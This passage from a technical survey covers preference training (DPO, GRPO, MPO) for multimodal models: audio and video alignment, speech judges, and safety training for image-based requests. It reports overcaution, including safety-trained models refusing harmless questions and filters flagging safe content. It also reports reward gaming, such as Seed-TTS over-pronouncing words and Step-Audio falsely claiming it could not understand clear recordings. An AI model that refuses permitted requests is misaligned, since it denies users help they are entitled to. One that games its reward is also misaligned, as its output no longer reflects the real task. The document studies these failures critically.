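$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{quality}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\ell(I,y_w)-\delta\big) - \log\sigma\big(\delta-\beta\,\ell(I,y_l)\big).$$

As before, $\ell$ is an answer's log-ratio. The threshold $\delta$ is a running average of recent values of $\beta\ell$, so the loss pushes $\beta\ell$ above that average for good answers and below it for bad ones. The supervised loss trains the model to write the chosen answer.

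The two extra losses address DPO's tendency to make even good answers less likely. In the earlier example, log-ratios of +2 and −3 gave the same DPO loss as −1 and −6. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\delta$ at 0, the quality loss is 1.15 in the first case and 1.18 in the second. The supervised loss differs more: for a chosen answer of 20 tokens, it is 0.15 per token higher in the second case. At least in this example, the supervised loss is therefore mainly what keeps good answers likely.

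Meng and colleagues list results for InternVL2.5 with and without MPO:

| Test | 8B | 8B with MPO | 38B | 38B with MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 64.4% | 68.9% | 71.9% | 73.8% |
| MathVision | 19.7% | 21.5% | 31.8% | 32.3% |
| WeMath | 53.5% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 66.2% |
| MathVerse | 39.5% | 35.5% | 49.4% | 46.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 12.3% | 7.8% | 32.0% | 25.6% |
| Meng and colleagues' school test | 45.6% | 34.5% | 58.0% | 48.3% |

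MPO improved MathVista and MathVision scores but lowered most of the others. The drop on the school test may be partly a format problem. The smaller MPO model scored 26.6% in mathematics and 25.0% in physics, close to what guessing among four options would give. Meng and colleagues chose the prompt and were comparing these models with their own. The results are a reason to doubt that MPO improves reasoning in general, but they don't show that it harms reasoning.

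### The sequences developers use now

Developers' published training sequences differ, but most of the well-known open models from 2025 now include reinforcement learning.

| Model | Steps after instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (early 2025) | DPO |
| Llama 4 (April 2025) | Online reinforcement learning, then a light DPO stage |
| Seed1.5-VL (May 2025) | Reinforcement learning with human feedback and automatic checks |
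| InternVL3.5 (August 2025) | MPO, then online reinforcement learning |
| Qwen3-VL and Qwen3-Omni (September 2025) | Distillation, then reinforcement learning with rules and judge models |
| MOSS-VL and Molmo2 (2026) | None |

InternVL3.5's online stage uses a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for the whole answer instead of one for each token. Xiaomi's MiMo-VL mixes several kinds of reward in one online stage, according to *A Survey on Post-Training of Multimodal Large Language Models*.

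The speech-producing part of Qwen3-Omni also has a DPO stage, which makes sense because no simple rule can check whether a voice sounds natural.

An and colleagues list on-policy distillation as a fourth kind of training, alongside pre-training, supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. A smaller model writes its own answers, and a stronger model supplies a target probability for each token. GRPO gives one reward for a whole answer, whereas on-policy distillation gives a signal at every token and needs no checkable result. However, the smaller model can also learn the stronger model's incorrect priors about images.

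The makers of closed models disclose less about training. OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 says that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but it does not describe a separate training sequence for images or audio, so it is unclear how closely the training of the strongest models resembles that of the open ones.

### Stored pairs or fresh answers

The main argument for stored pairs is that training on them takes less compute. In its first GRPO stage, Vision-R1 generated 16 answers to each question, or 160,000 answers for one pass over 10,000 problems. At 2,000 tokens each, that is 320 million tokens of new text. DPO only processes existing text, and a developer can reuse the same pairs for several experiments. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, also consider DPO more stable.

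Stored pairs are also the better choice when only people can judge the answers, as with tone or the usefulness of a description. An online method would need a reward model or judge, which the policy could learn to exploit. Pairs can also help when the model never solves a problem by itself, because GRPO then has no correct answer to reinforce, while someone else can supply one for a pair. But DPO learns little from text the model would hardly ever write, so supervised training on the answer should probably come first.

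Online sampling makes sense when a reliable rule can check the answers and the model sometimes succeeds. The sampled answers contain the model's current mistakes, and the comparison changes as the model improves. Pan and colleagues point out that fixed pairs cannot adapt to what the model has learned. A set collected at the start may keep correcting errors the model no longer makes.

Many developers use both preference optimization and online reinforcement learning, though in different orders. The InternVL team runs MPO first, to give online training a stable start that takes little compute. Meta ran DPO last in Llama 4, after reinforcement learning, where it can correct faults in style that rules don't detect. *LMM-R1*, *Vision-R1* and *MM-Eureka* compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, but none of them compares GRPO with DPO on the same model and questions, so they can't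 show which order is better or how much the online stage adds.

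## Sound, speech and video

Researchers developed most of the methods described so far on still images. Preferences are harder to collect for sound and video, which take time to play. An annotator can take in two pictures at a glance or skim two written answers, but has to play two recordings one after the other and remember the first during the second. Speech also carries tone, emphasis and timing that a transcript loses, and these are often the only way to tell whether "That's just great" is praise or a complaint.

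Listeners also often disagree. The review *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications* (Broukhim, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators agreed on only 60% of comparisons of generated music, compared with 75% for text summaries. *Align Anything* also found low agreement on audio. Longer clips may help. In a study of emotional speech cited in the review, agreement rose with clip length between one and five seconds.

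### Few studies and few public datasets

Broukhim and colleagues screened about 500 papers, collected in March 2025, and found only 30 that applied preference learning to audio. Half dealt with emotion, mostly recognising it in speech. Eleven used newer methods such as DPO or reinforcement learning. Of these, four used human judgements, one apparently only through an existing model of listeners' ratings. Another four built their preference pairs artificially, for example by treating real speech as better than synthetic speech, or a melody's own chords as better than random ones. The other three used automatic scores as rewards.

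The count of 30 is probably too low, because the search terms left out "speech" and the reviewers considered only the most cited fifth of preprints.

The review lists six datasets in which people compared recordings directly, and four of them are public. They cover pop songs, the geographical origin of music, emotional speech and sounds for horror games, so they are of little use for training a voice assistant. None of the four artificial datasets is public.

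Automatic scores are an unreliable substitute for listeners. In the review's 14 comparisons from nine studies, the scores matched human judgement in eight and failed to match in five, and the result was unclear in one. Two of the 14 treated scores from NISQA, a model that predicts listeners' ratings, as human judgements. Word error rate, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, matched listeners' judgements in two studies of generated speech but not in a study of speech disorders.

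Training on such scores can also backfire. Seed-TTS spoke slowly and over-pronounced its words when it was rewarded for a low word error rate. Step-Audio, trained with a reward model, learned to say it could not understand clear recordings.

### Answering from the transcript

A model can often answer a question about a recording from the words alone, just as it can answer some questions about images blind. To measure what the sound adds, Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, tested 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 92 tasks. They computed two gains:

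$$S = O - T, \qquad H = AO - A.$$

Here $O$ is accuracy with the original recording, $T$ with a synthetic voice reading the transcript, $A$ with the written transcript, and $AO$ with the transcript and recording together. Both gains should be near zero if the words alone are enough to answer the question, and they were near zero on questions about what was said.

The table shows accuracy and the gain $S$ for two other kinds of task. Voice tasks concern properties of the whole recording, such as the speaker's emotion or the number of speakers. Pattern tasks concern details within it, such as which word the speaker stressed. The results for the gain $H$ were similar.

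| Model | Voice tasks | Gain $S$ | Pattern tasks | Gain $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 open models | 46.7% | 9.8 | 33.5% | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.3% | 27.7 | 75.4% | 26.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 34.7% | −0.4 | 35.4% | 2.5 |
| Gemma 4 12B, further trained | 53.6% | 12.6 | 66.2% | 29.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 56.7% | 18.3 | 34.0% | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, further trained | 69.5% | 30.3 | 78.4% | 38.9 |

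The open models make little use of the recording on pattern tasks, even though the information often reaches them. A simple classifier using Gemma's early activations could tell which of two passages was higher in pitch with 97.9% accuracy, while Gemma itself answered correctly 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Peng and colleagues then trained small sets of added weights in the layers where this information faded, using 103,878 labelled questions and no preference pairs. Both models improved greatly. Qwen then beat Gemini on pattern tasks, but the comparison was uneven because the training questions had the same formats as many of the test tasks.

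Other models may fail because they cannot detect the cue. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) therefore first tests each model on audio whose words do not reveal the cue. Five of the six models passed. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 identified emotional tone in only 9.9% of cases, below the 12.5% expected from guessing, so its preference for text in the other tests does not show that it ignores a tone it can recognise.

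When words and sound conflict, models tend to follow the words. In *DEAF* (2026), models often scored above 60% on sensitivity to changes in the sound but below 20% on resistance to misleading text. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) compares how voice systems act after hearing a caller with how they act after reading their own transcript of the call. Only 11 of 23 systems acted on anything beyond the words, and only one of the seven commercial real-time agents did.

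Current models do get some benefit from the recording, however. On *GlobeAudio* (2026), a multilingual test, Qwen3-Omni-Flash scored an average of 8.69 points lower when it received a transcript instead of the audio.

### Preference pairs against invented sounds

Models also describe sounds that are not in a recording. *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts mDPO to this problem. mDPO uses a cropped picture as the negative example, which has no exact equivalent in sound, so the paper tests recordings with added noise, masked sections or reversed audio instead.

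*Audio Hallucination Attacks* (2026) provides 120,000 pairs of answers for standard DPO. If every preferred answer denied that a sound was present, the model could learn to deny all sounds, so the set also includes questions about sounds that are present. For these questions, the rejected answer omits a real sound or invents one.

### Learning from written critiques

Ji and colleagues use the written feedback they collected for *Align Anything* to make new preference pairs:

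1. They train a feedback model on the collected critiques, so that it can criticise new answers and suggest changes.
2. The model to be aligned answers a question.
3. The feedback model writes a critique of that answer.
4. The first model rewrites its answer using the critique. The new version becomes the chosen answer and the old one the rejected answer.

For a recording of a dog barking in the rain, the first answer might mention only the dog. The critique would note that the answer omitted the rain, and the rewritten answer would include both. DPO or PPO then trains the model on such pairs of answers.

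The paper reports an average improvement 5.83 times that of ordinary preference training. The table gives the DPO scores, and its last column divides the gain from critique-based pairs by the gain from ordinary pairs.

| Task and test | Before | Ordinary DPO | DPO with critiques | Ratio of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image questions, LLaVA-Bench (7B) | 90.03 | 88.20 | 97.36 | None (DPO lowered the score) |
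| Image questions, LLaVA-Bench (13B) | 90.46 | 98.36 | 100.33 | 1.2 |
| Image questions, MIA-Bench (7B) | 61.15 | 64.30 | 65.32 | 1.3 |
| Image questions, MIA-Bench (13B) | 70.34 | 70.72 | 75.43 | 13.4 |
| Generated images, ImageReward | −0.80 | −0.65 | −0.46 | 2.3 |
| Generated images, HPS v2 | 25.19 | 25.56 | 25.62 | 1.2 |
| Mixed text and images, InterleavedBench | 1.63 | 1.65 | 1.70 | 3.5 |
| Video questions, Video-ChatGPT | 3.01 | 3.03 | 3.29 | 14.0 |
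| Audio questions, AIR-Bench | 6.61 | 6.64 | 6.71 | 3.3 |

The eight ratios average 5.0, so the published figure must come from a somewhat different calculation. Two of the ratios exceed 13 because ordinary DPO had almost no effect in those cases. Without these two, the average is 2.1.

On a ten-point scale, ordinary DPO raised the audio score by 0.03 points, and DPO with critiques raised it by 0.10. The second gain is more than three times the first, but it is only 1.5% of the starting score. The ratio is also very sensitive to rounding, and the published scores are consistent with any value from about 2.5 to 5. PPO without critiques lowered the audio score to 6.49, while PPO with critiques gave 6.63, about the same as the starting score.

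Critiques made a clear difference on some image tests, but the reason is less clear. The critique pairs contained the trained model's own answers, while the ordinary pairs contained answers from a pool of 27 models. The hallucination experiments suggest that using the model's own (on-policy) answers can help even without critiques.

Training the feedback model improved the revised answers about audio. When the untrained model criticised its own answers, the revised answers beat the originals in 47.5% of comparisons, compared with 64.5% when the trained feedback model provided the criticism. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged these comparisons, so the results may partly reflect its biases.

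### Rewards that follow a stated criterion

Most reward models learn one fixed standard for a good answer. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lets the user state the criteria. For example, the better of two generated recordings of a storm could depend on whether the user wants louder thunder or a calmer mood.

Their benchmark has 3,725 pairs across nine tasks, including answers about audio and video, generated sound and 3D objects. Three doctoral students wrote the criteria and labelled the pairs. They discarded 23% of the examples for unsuitable criteria, then another 15% because their preferences conflicted.

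Generated audio was the hardest task. The six existing models that accept sound averaged 52.6% when they had to choose the better clip in each pair, barely better than chance, and 34.8% when they could also declare a tie. With ties allowed, the next-lowest averages were 48.6% for edited images and 54.0% for 3D objects, compared with 67.3% for written answers to text. All the audio clips came from one generator, Tango, so the two clips in a pair may have been unusually similar.

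The researchers' own reward model was trained on 317,000 pairs, of which 69,000 came with a written criterion. When those 69,000 were left out of training, average accuracy fell from 65.4% to 58.7%. None of the training pairs involved sound, yet the model had the highest scores on both audio tasks.

### Describing a video and its soundtrack

A good description of a video has to cover what happens, in what order, and what can be heard. *video-SALMONN 2* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) scores descriptions by events. A language model splits a human-approved description into single events, such as "a door slams". It then counts how many of these a new description leaves out, and how many events the new one gets wrong or invents. Dividing each count by the number of events in the approved description gives a missing rate and a hallucination rate, and their sum is the error rate.

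In each training round, the model writes two descriptions of every video. The one with the lower error rate becomes the chosen answer, and pairs with similar error rates drop out. The loss adds a supervised term for the reference description $y^*$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x)\big], \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Here $x$ stands for the video and the request. Progress stalled after about 1,000 steps, so the researchers made the current model the new reference model and started another round with new descriptions. Replacing the reference resets every margin to zero, which restores each pair's full weight in the DPO loss. They ran six rounds. Without the supervised term, results were slightly better in the first round but worse from the second onwards.

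| Model | Missing | Hallucinated | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model (no sound) | 23.3% | 27.4% | 50.7% |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 10.0% | 12.9% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o (no sound) | 17.0% | 14.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.8% | 16.5% | 38.3% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 56.8% | 8.9% | 65.7% |

VideoLLaMA 2's descriptions contain the fewest invented details because they are very short. The abstract attributes a 28-point reduction in errors to the preference training, but the starting model could not process sound, so some of the reduction must come from adding an audio encoder and from the supervised training that followed. GPT-3.5 also did the counting for both the training pairs and the test, which favours the trained model, although a ranking by human evaluators supported the results.

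### What speech judges reward

Because listening is slow, developers increasingly use models to judge speech. *M5-TTS* (2026) presents a speech generator and evaluates it with an in-house judge trained on about 100,000 human comparisons. The judge's choice changed on 23 of 311 pairs when the two clips swapped places. *REAL* (2026) starts from a public dataset called SpeechJudge and links the verdicts on 11,947 pairs to specific moments in the recordings.

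Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, changed one property of a clip at a time and asked five judges to compare the changed clip with the original. The table gives the share of choices that went to the changed clip, counting each tie as half a choice.

| Change | Judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Same meaning in richer wording | 70.7% | 54.7% |
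| Happy instead of neutral | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 40.3% | 21.7% |

Adding silence or repeating the sentence made a clip less popular with the judges, so length alone does not explain their preference for richer wording. Playing all clips at the same volume would remove the bias toward louder clips, but collecting more human labels would not, because people liked the louder clip at least as much as the judges did. The human figures are rough because the listeners heard only 12 to 18 pairs for each change. In their written reasons, the judges rarely mentioned the property that had changed their verdict.

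A judge of a voice assistant must also decide whether a reply suits the user's tone. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, 2026) used a speech generator to voice the same words in two emotional tones and a language model to write a suitable reply for each. Given one recording and both replies, Gemini 3 Pro chose the suitable reply 55.2% of the time, or 65.3% when told to pay attention to the emotion. When given both recordings and asked to match them to the replies, it was right 91.0% of the time. The model can evidently distinguish the tones but often fails to use the difference when it is given only one recording.

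The ordinary comparison was hard for both models and people. No model exceeded 54.5%, and seven students scored between 54% and 72%. On longer conversations, where the judge had to work out what had frustrated the user, four students scored 88–94%.

Model judges also declare fewer ties than people do. In *SpeechCritic* (Huo, Mehta and colleagues, 2026), 20 Japanese listeners compared clips on five qualities, such as emotion and timing, and called 55.1% of the comparisons ties, while Gemini 3.1 Pro called 19.8% ties. The researchers used about 300 human-labelled comparisons to find acoustic measurements that predicted people's verdicts, then gave Gemini the predictions as hints. Its agreement with people on the five qualities rose by 6.3 points, but its choice of the better clip overall did not improve.

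They then trained a seven-billion-parameter judge on more than 10,000 comparisons that Gemini had labelled this way. After supervised training, the judge picked the better clip 81.8% of the time when all three listeners agreed, and 52.2% when they were split.

*MER 2026* (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) asked people which of two descriptions better captured the emotion in a video. It kept only 380 of 1,000 examples because the annotators disagreed on the rest. With one tie removed, the best model, Qwen2.5-Omni, was right on 78.9%. Qwen2.5-VL, which cannot process audio, was right on only four fewer examples (77.8%), although the researchers conclude that a judge needs all the inputs.

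### Models that reply in speech

A spoken reply has to say the right thing and sound right. It may contain hundreds of sound tokens but receive only one preference label, so training that improves the content can damage the voice. *WavAlign* (2026) limits preference updates to the part of the output that carries meaning and trains the sound separately, on explicit targets. It also adjusts the balance between the two during training, based on the model's sampled replies, and gives the preference signal less weight when it appears unreliable.

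Wording is a separate problem, because models trained on text tend to answer in a written style. *Speech-Worthy Alignment for Japanese SpeechLLMs via Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses preference pairs in which the chosen answer is accurate and in natural spoken Japanese. It keeps only pairs whose answers differ greatly in how well they suit speech.

Some systems listen while they talk and produce speech in short, fixed-length blocks. A listener's preference usually concerns a whole reply, so *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) develops a way to apply AI-generated preferences about complete utterances to these models.

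### Does training on one kind of input harm another?

*Omni-Reward* includes the most direct test, in which Jin and colleagues trained the same model (MiniCPM-o-2.6) on different parts of their data and measured its accuracy as a judge, with ties allowed.

| Training pairs | Text answers | Answers about images | Answers about audio | Generated images | Generated audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 51.9% | 60.5% | 47.4% | 21.9% |
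| Text answers | 74.3% | 54.7% | 69.8% | 45.4% | 56.0% |
| Answers about images | 74.5% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 41.5% | 61.3% |
| Generated images and video | 52.3% | 45.8% | 59.4% | 58.9% | 56.9% |
| All of these | 75.3% | 60.2% | 70.6% | 58.4% | 64.0% |

Learning to judge written answers also helped the model judge answers about audio, but made it worse at judging generated images. Training on generated images and video lowered its accuracy on text answers by nine points. Training on all the data avoided both losses.

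The large gains on generated audio come partly from the scoring. For the trained versions, the researchers chose the cut-off for declaring a tie that gave the highest accuracy, while the untrained model had to declare ties itself. Without ties, training on all the data raised accuracy on generated audio only from 54.8% to 66.4%. The nine-point loss on text answers is more convincing because it appeared despite the trained versions' scoring advantage.

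Training video-SALMONN 2 only on descriptions slightly weakened its question answering, so Tang and colleagues added questions to the final training round. The finished model still scored about a point lower than its starting model on the video tests NeXT-QA and MLVU, but 4.5 points higher on Video-MME, where sound helps. In an earlier version of the work, *Enhancing Multimodal LLM for Detailed and Accurate Video Captioning* (2024), the model needed a separate repair stage after DPO.

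A model that processes video and audio may report barking that isn't in the soundtrack because the video shows a dog. *Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) counters this with preference pairs that include videos with swapped soundtracks. The method reduced invented sounds in several models, but some versions of the pairs made the model rely too much on sound, and its accuracy on a test of invented visual content fell below the starting model's.

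*Beyond the Transcript* protected the model's existing skills by penalising changes to its answers on 16,000 questions about the content of speech. Accuracy on tasks that need only the words then stayed within one point of the original. Without the penalty, it fell by 10.5 points for Gemma and 5.6 for Qwen.

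## Safety training for requests that include images

Developers train text-only language models to refuse harmful requests. When such a model learns to process images, some of its refusals weaken. An image can also make a request harmful even if the text is harmless on its own.

### Why refusals learned from text may not carry over

In *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and Vicuna, the language model it was built from, on the text-only questions in XSTest. Vicuna failed to refuse 9.5% of the harmful questions and LLaVA failed to refuse 26.5%, so learning to handle images had weakened refusals even for plain text. A filter model flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's training data as unsafe, but retraining without them lowered LLaVA's rate only to 22.5%. Either the filter missed many harmful examples, or ordinary training on images also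 makes a model less likely to refuse.

Images also create new kinds of harmful request. The picture may be harmful, or a harmless picture may come with a harmful instruction. In the hardest cases, the picture and the instruction are harmful only in combination. For example, a user might send a photograph of poisonous wild mushrooms and ask, "How should I cook these?" The best answer is a warning, because a recipe could make the user ill, but nothing in the words would trigger a refusal learned from text.

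Zong and colleagues tested whether text-only safety data would be enough by training LLaVA on it, along with 5,000 examples from the model's ordinary training set. The model then refused every plain harmful request in a text-only test, but still answered 85.1% of harmful requests about harmless images, compared with 87.5% before this training. Safety data with images lowered the rate to 0.9%. When the safety data was text-only, every example with an image came from the ordinary training set, so the model may have learned to answer whenever there was an image.

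### Datasets for safety training

The image-based data in that experiment was VLGuard, which Zong and colleagues built from 2,000 images. GPT-4V wrote one question and answer for each of the 977 harmful images. For each of the 1,023 harmless ones, it wrote both a harmless question with an answer and a harmful question with a refusal. A model trained on this data therefore can't tell from a harmless image alone whether to refuse.

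VLGuard contains answers to imitate, not preference pairs. In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected answers from 12 models and had GPT-4V pick the better of two, considering harmlessness and helpfulness together. They asked it twice, swapping the order of the answers, to reduce its bias towards one position. A safety classifier flagged 42.2% of the rejected answers and 11.7% of the chosen ones as unsafe, so if the classifier is right, about one pair in nine trains the model towards an unsafe answer.

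*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced BeaverTails-V, a dataset that records separately which answer in each pair is more helpful and which is safer. It also grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. The paper refers to human preferences but also cites earlier evidence that GPT-4o labels data as accurately as people do, so it is unclear who labelled the pairs.

| Dataset | Size | Labeller | Helpfulness and safety |
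|---|---|---|---|
| VLGuard | 2,000 images, about 3,000 questions with answers | GPT-4V | No preference labels |
| SPA-VL | 93,258 training pairs (100,788 examples in total) | GPT-4V | One joint preference |
| BeaverTails-V | About 32,000 prompts with two answers each | Unclear | Separate preferences |
| MM-RLHF, safety part | 1,999 questions | People | Separate scores, one overall ranking |

None of these datasets covers spoken requests, and Ji and colleagues leave other types of input to future work. The studies therefore don't show whether safety training on text or images carries over to speech.

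### Keeping harm below a limit

With a single preference label, someone has to decide how much helpfulness is worth a given amount of harm, for example when comparing a blunt refusal that is safe but useless with a detailed answer that may be useful but dangerous. Separate labels for helpfulness and harm make it possible to train a reward model $R$ on the first and a cost model $C$ on the second.

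The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would teach the cost model only which of two answers is worse. To set a limit, it also needs a fixed point that separates safe from unsafe. Ji and colleagues therefore add a second part to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(y_1)-C(y_2))\big] - k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u_1C(y_1))+\log\sigma(u_2C(y_2))\big].$$

$y_1$ is the more harmful answer and $y_2$ the safer one. The label $u$ is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The weight $k$ applies to the second part, which pushes the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it.

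Reinforcement learning then maximises $R - \lambda C$, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ changes during training:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha\,(\bar{C} - b), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le \lambda_{\max}.$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is the average cost of recent answers, $b$ is the limit, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question has a reward of 3 and a cost of +1, while an answer that explains the danger has a reward of 2 and a cost of −1. Each answer's score is its reward minus $\lambda$ times its cost. When $\lambda$ is 0.2, the detailed answer scores 2.8 and the safer one 2.2. If the average cost is above the limit, $\lambda$ rises, and when it reaches 1 the detailed answer scores 2 and the safer one 3. When the average cost falls below the limit, $\lambda$ falls again and helpfulness counts for more.

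In the experiments, $\lambda$ soon reached its upper bound, stayed there while unsafe answers became rarer, and eventually fell to zero. Training could collapse without the bound. When $\lambda$ was fixed, the results depended heavily on its value.

The stated goal is to keep every answer's cost below the limit, but the training update uses the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +5 average −0.4, so training could meet a limit of zero even if one answer in ten was clearly harmful. The cost model also makes mistakes. After training on 30,000 examples, it picked the safer answer in 80.4% of pairs, while the reward model picked the more helpful one in 86.3%.

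Ji and colleagues had GPT-4o compare answers from the trained models with those from the original models. On BeaverTails-V, the trained LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the safer answer in 57.9% of comparisons and the more helpful one in 77.0%. DPO on the helpfulness labels alone made the model less safe, and it gave the safer answer in only 23.5% of comparisons, so safety and helpfulness conflict in this data.

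Training for safety alone made the model much safer, with win rates of 79.3% for DPO and 95.7% for PPO. Safety-only DPO also had a higher safety win rate than the combined method on the other four tests. The combined method better balances safety and helpfulness. On VLGuard, its helpfulness win rate was 79.3%, compared with 58.5% for safety-only PPO.

The grading makes it easier to improve helpfulness and safety scores together. GPT-4o was instructed to give a plain refusal no credit for helpfulness and only a neutral safety score, so a longer answer that discourages the request and suggests an alternative can score higher on both. All five tests also come from safety benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence of helpfulness on everyday requests.

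### MM-RLHF's safety results

LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average unsafe rate fell from 40.2% to 13.9% after training on *MM-RLHF*. The average weights six tests equally, although one has 18 items and another has 600. Two of the tests come from VLGuard, which also supplied training data, so they resemble what the model was trained on. These two account for two-thirds of the improvement. On the other four tests, the average still fell by about half, from 25.2% to 12.1%.

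Other results were worse. The model's accuracy at identifying dangerous objects and risks fell from 82% to 76%, a loss of 30 out of 500 items, which is slightly more than chance would explain. The model may have become reluctant to discuss dangerous objects, but the paper doesn't investigate this, and the two smaller models improved on the same test. The success rate of one kind of attack using altered images rose from 37% to 40%, a difference of only three images out of 100.

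Training reduced unsafe behaviour by a relative 65% for LLaVA-OneVision-7B, 28% for the half-billion-parameter version and 17% for the one-billion-parameter InternVL2 model. The paper states a reduction of at least 50%, which its table shows only for the largest model.

### When the question gives the harm away

Many safety benchmarks have the same weakness that blind tests reveal in ability benchmarks, which is that the text is often enough without the image. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a safety classifier to judge the requests in four benchmarks with and without their images. In JailbreakV, the classifier flagged 65.4% of requests as unsafe with the image, and 65.0% were also flagged from the text alone. The gap was below one percentage point in all four benchmarks.

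Their own benchmark, VLSBench, has 2,241 images with questions that sound harmless without the picture. An answer counts as safe if it is a refusal or includes a suitable warning. The table shows the share of safe answers on two older benchmarks and on VLSBench, along with scores on MM-Vet, a test of general abilities.

| Model and training | SafeBench | VLSafe | VLSBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
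| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 50.6% | 25.3% | 6.6% | 29.8 |
| Text-only safety examples | 96.4% | 99.6% | 14.0% | 30.6 |
| VLGuard, supervised | 99.2% | 96.0% | 21.3% | 25.8 |
| SPA-VL, DPO | 96.6% | 99.9% | 27.0% | 27.4 |
| SPA-VL, PPO | 96.4% | 99.7% | 35.5% | 17.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 87.2% | 77.5% | 13.8% | 53.8 |
| Text-only safety examples | 98.8% | 99.9% | 67.4% | 46.5 |
| Image-based safety examples | 100% | 99.2% | 78.4% | 30.3 |

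Text-only training appears to solve the problem on the older benchmarks, but on VLSBench it is clearly worse than training with images. For Qwen2-VL, though, text-only training still produced more than 80% of the gain, so the value of safety data with images depends on the model.

Closed models also did poorly. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave safe answers to 49.8% of the requests and GPT-4o to 21.4%. GPT-4o had helped select the requests by filtering out the safe ones, so it could apparently recognise many of the risks when asked to look for them. Adding a safety instruction raised LLaVA's score from 6.6% to 44.5% on a sample of 500 requests, more than any of the training methods achieved on the full benchmark. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the frontier models of late 2026.

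A model can score well on VLSBench without understanding the danger. On a sample of 200 requests, Qwen2-VL's share of safe answers rose from 16.0% to 29.5% when Hu and colleagues removed the images, even though the remaining questions sound harmless. The model probably refused some of them because it had no picture to examine. The benchmark also contains only risky requests, so a model that attached a warning to every answer would score very well.

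### What safety training costs

A model can become safer by refusing too many requests, including harmless ones. XSTest checks for this with 250 harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a Python program. LLaVA answered 91.2% of them before safety training and 41.6% after training on VLGuard alone. Its average score on image-based ability tests hardly changed (61.4 before and 61.6 after), so the usual benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

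Adding 5,000 ordinary examples to the safety data raised the share of harmless questions that the retrained LLaVA answered to 80.8%, and the share of harmful ones from zero to 6.0%. Vicuna, the original language model, had answered 74.0% of the harmless questions and 9.5% of the harmful ones, so the retrained LLaVA was both safer and less prone to needless refusals. This is the best evidence for Zong and colleagues' claim that safety training barely reduces a model's helpfulness, although it comes from text-only questions.

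In the VLSBench experiments, by contrast, the versions of LLaVA and Qwen2-VL that scored highest on VLSBench scored lowest on MM-Vet. Qwen2-VL's MM-Vet score fell from 53.8 to 30.3 after training on image-based safety examples. It also lost seven points on MMStar, so the drop was not limited to open-ended answers. Some of this loss may come from training a strong model on a small, narrow set of answers, in which case more varied data could reduce it.

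*MM-RLHF* reports better safety along with higher scores for conversation and reading text. But few of its questions concern safety, and the others probably produced most of the gains in ability. The results suggest that safety and ability can improve in the same training run. The paper doesn't compare training with and without the safety questions, so it is unclear whether they limited the gains in ability.

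Separate filters can also block harmless content. Ji and colleagues trained a filter, Beaver-Guard-V, that checks requests and answers and has the model try again if it finds a problem. On their test data, it wrongly flagged 20% of the safe cases, compared with 71% for Llama Guard 3 Vision, an existing filter.

Testing whether a model needlessly refuses requests with images requires harmless pictures and questions that look risky. MOSSBench, which Xirui Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, tests multimodal models for this oversensitivity. Neither *MM-RLHF* nor *Safe RLHF-V* reports results on it, so some of their safety gains could come from refusing harmless requests.
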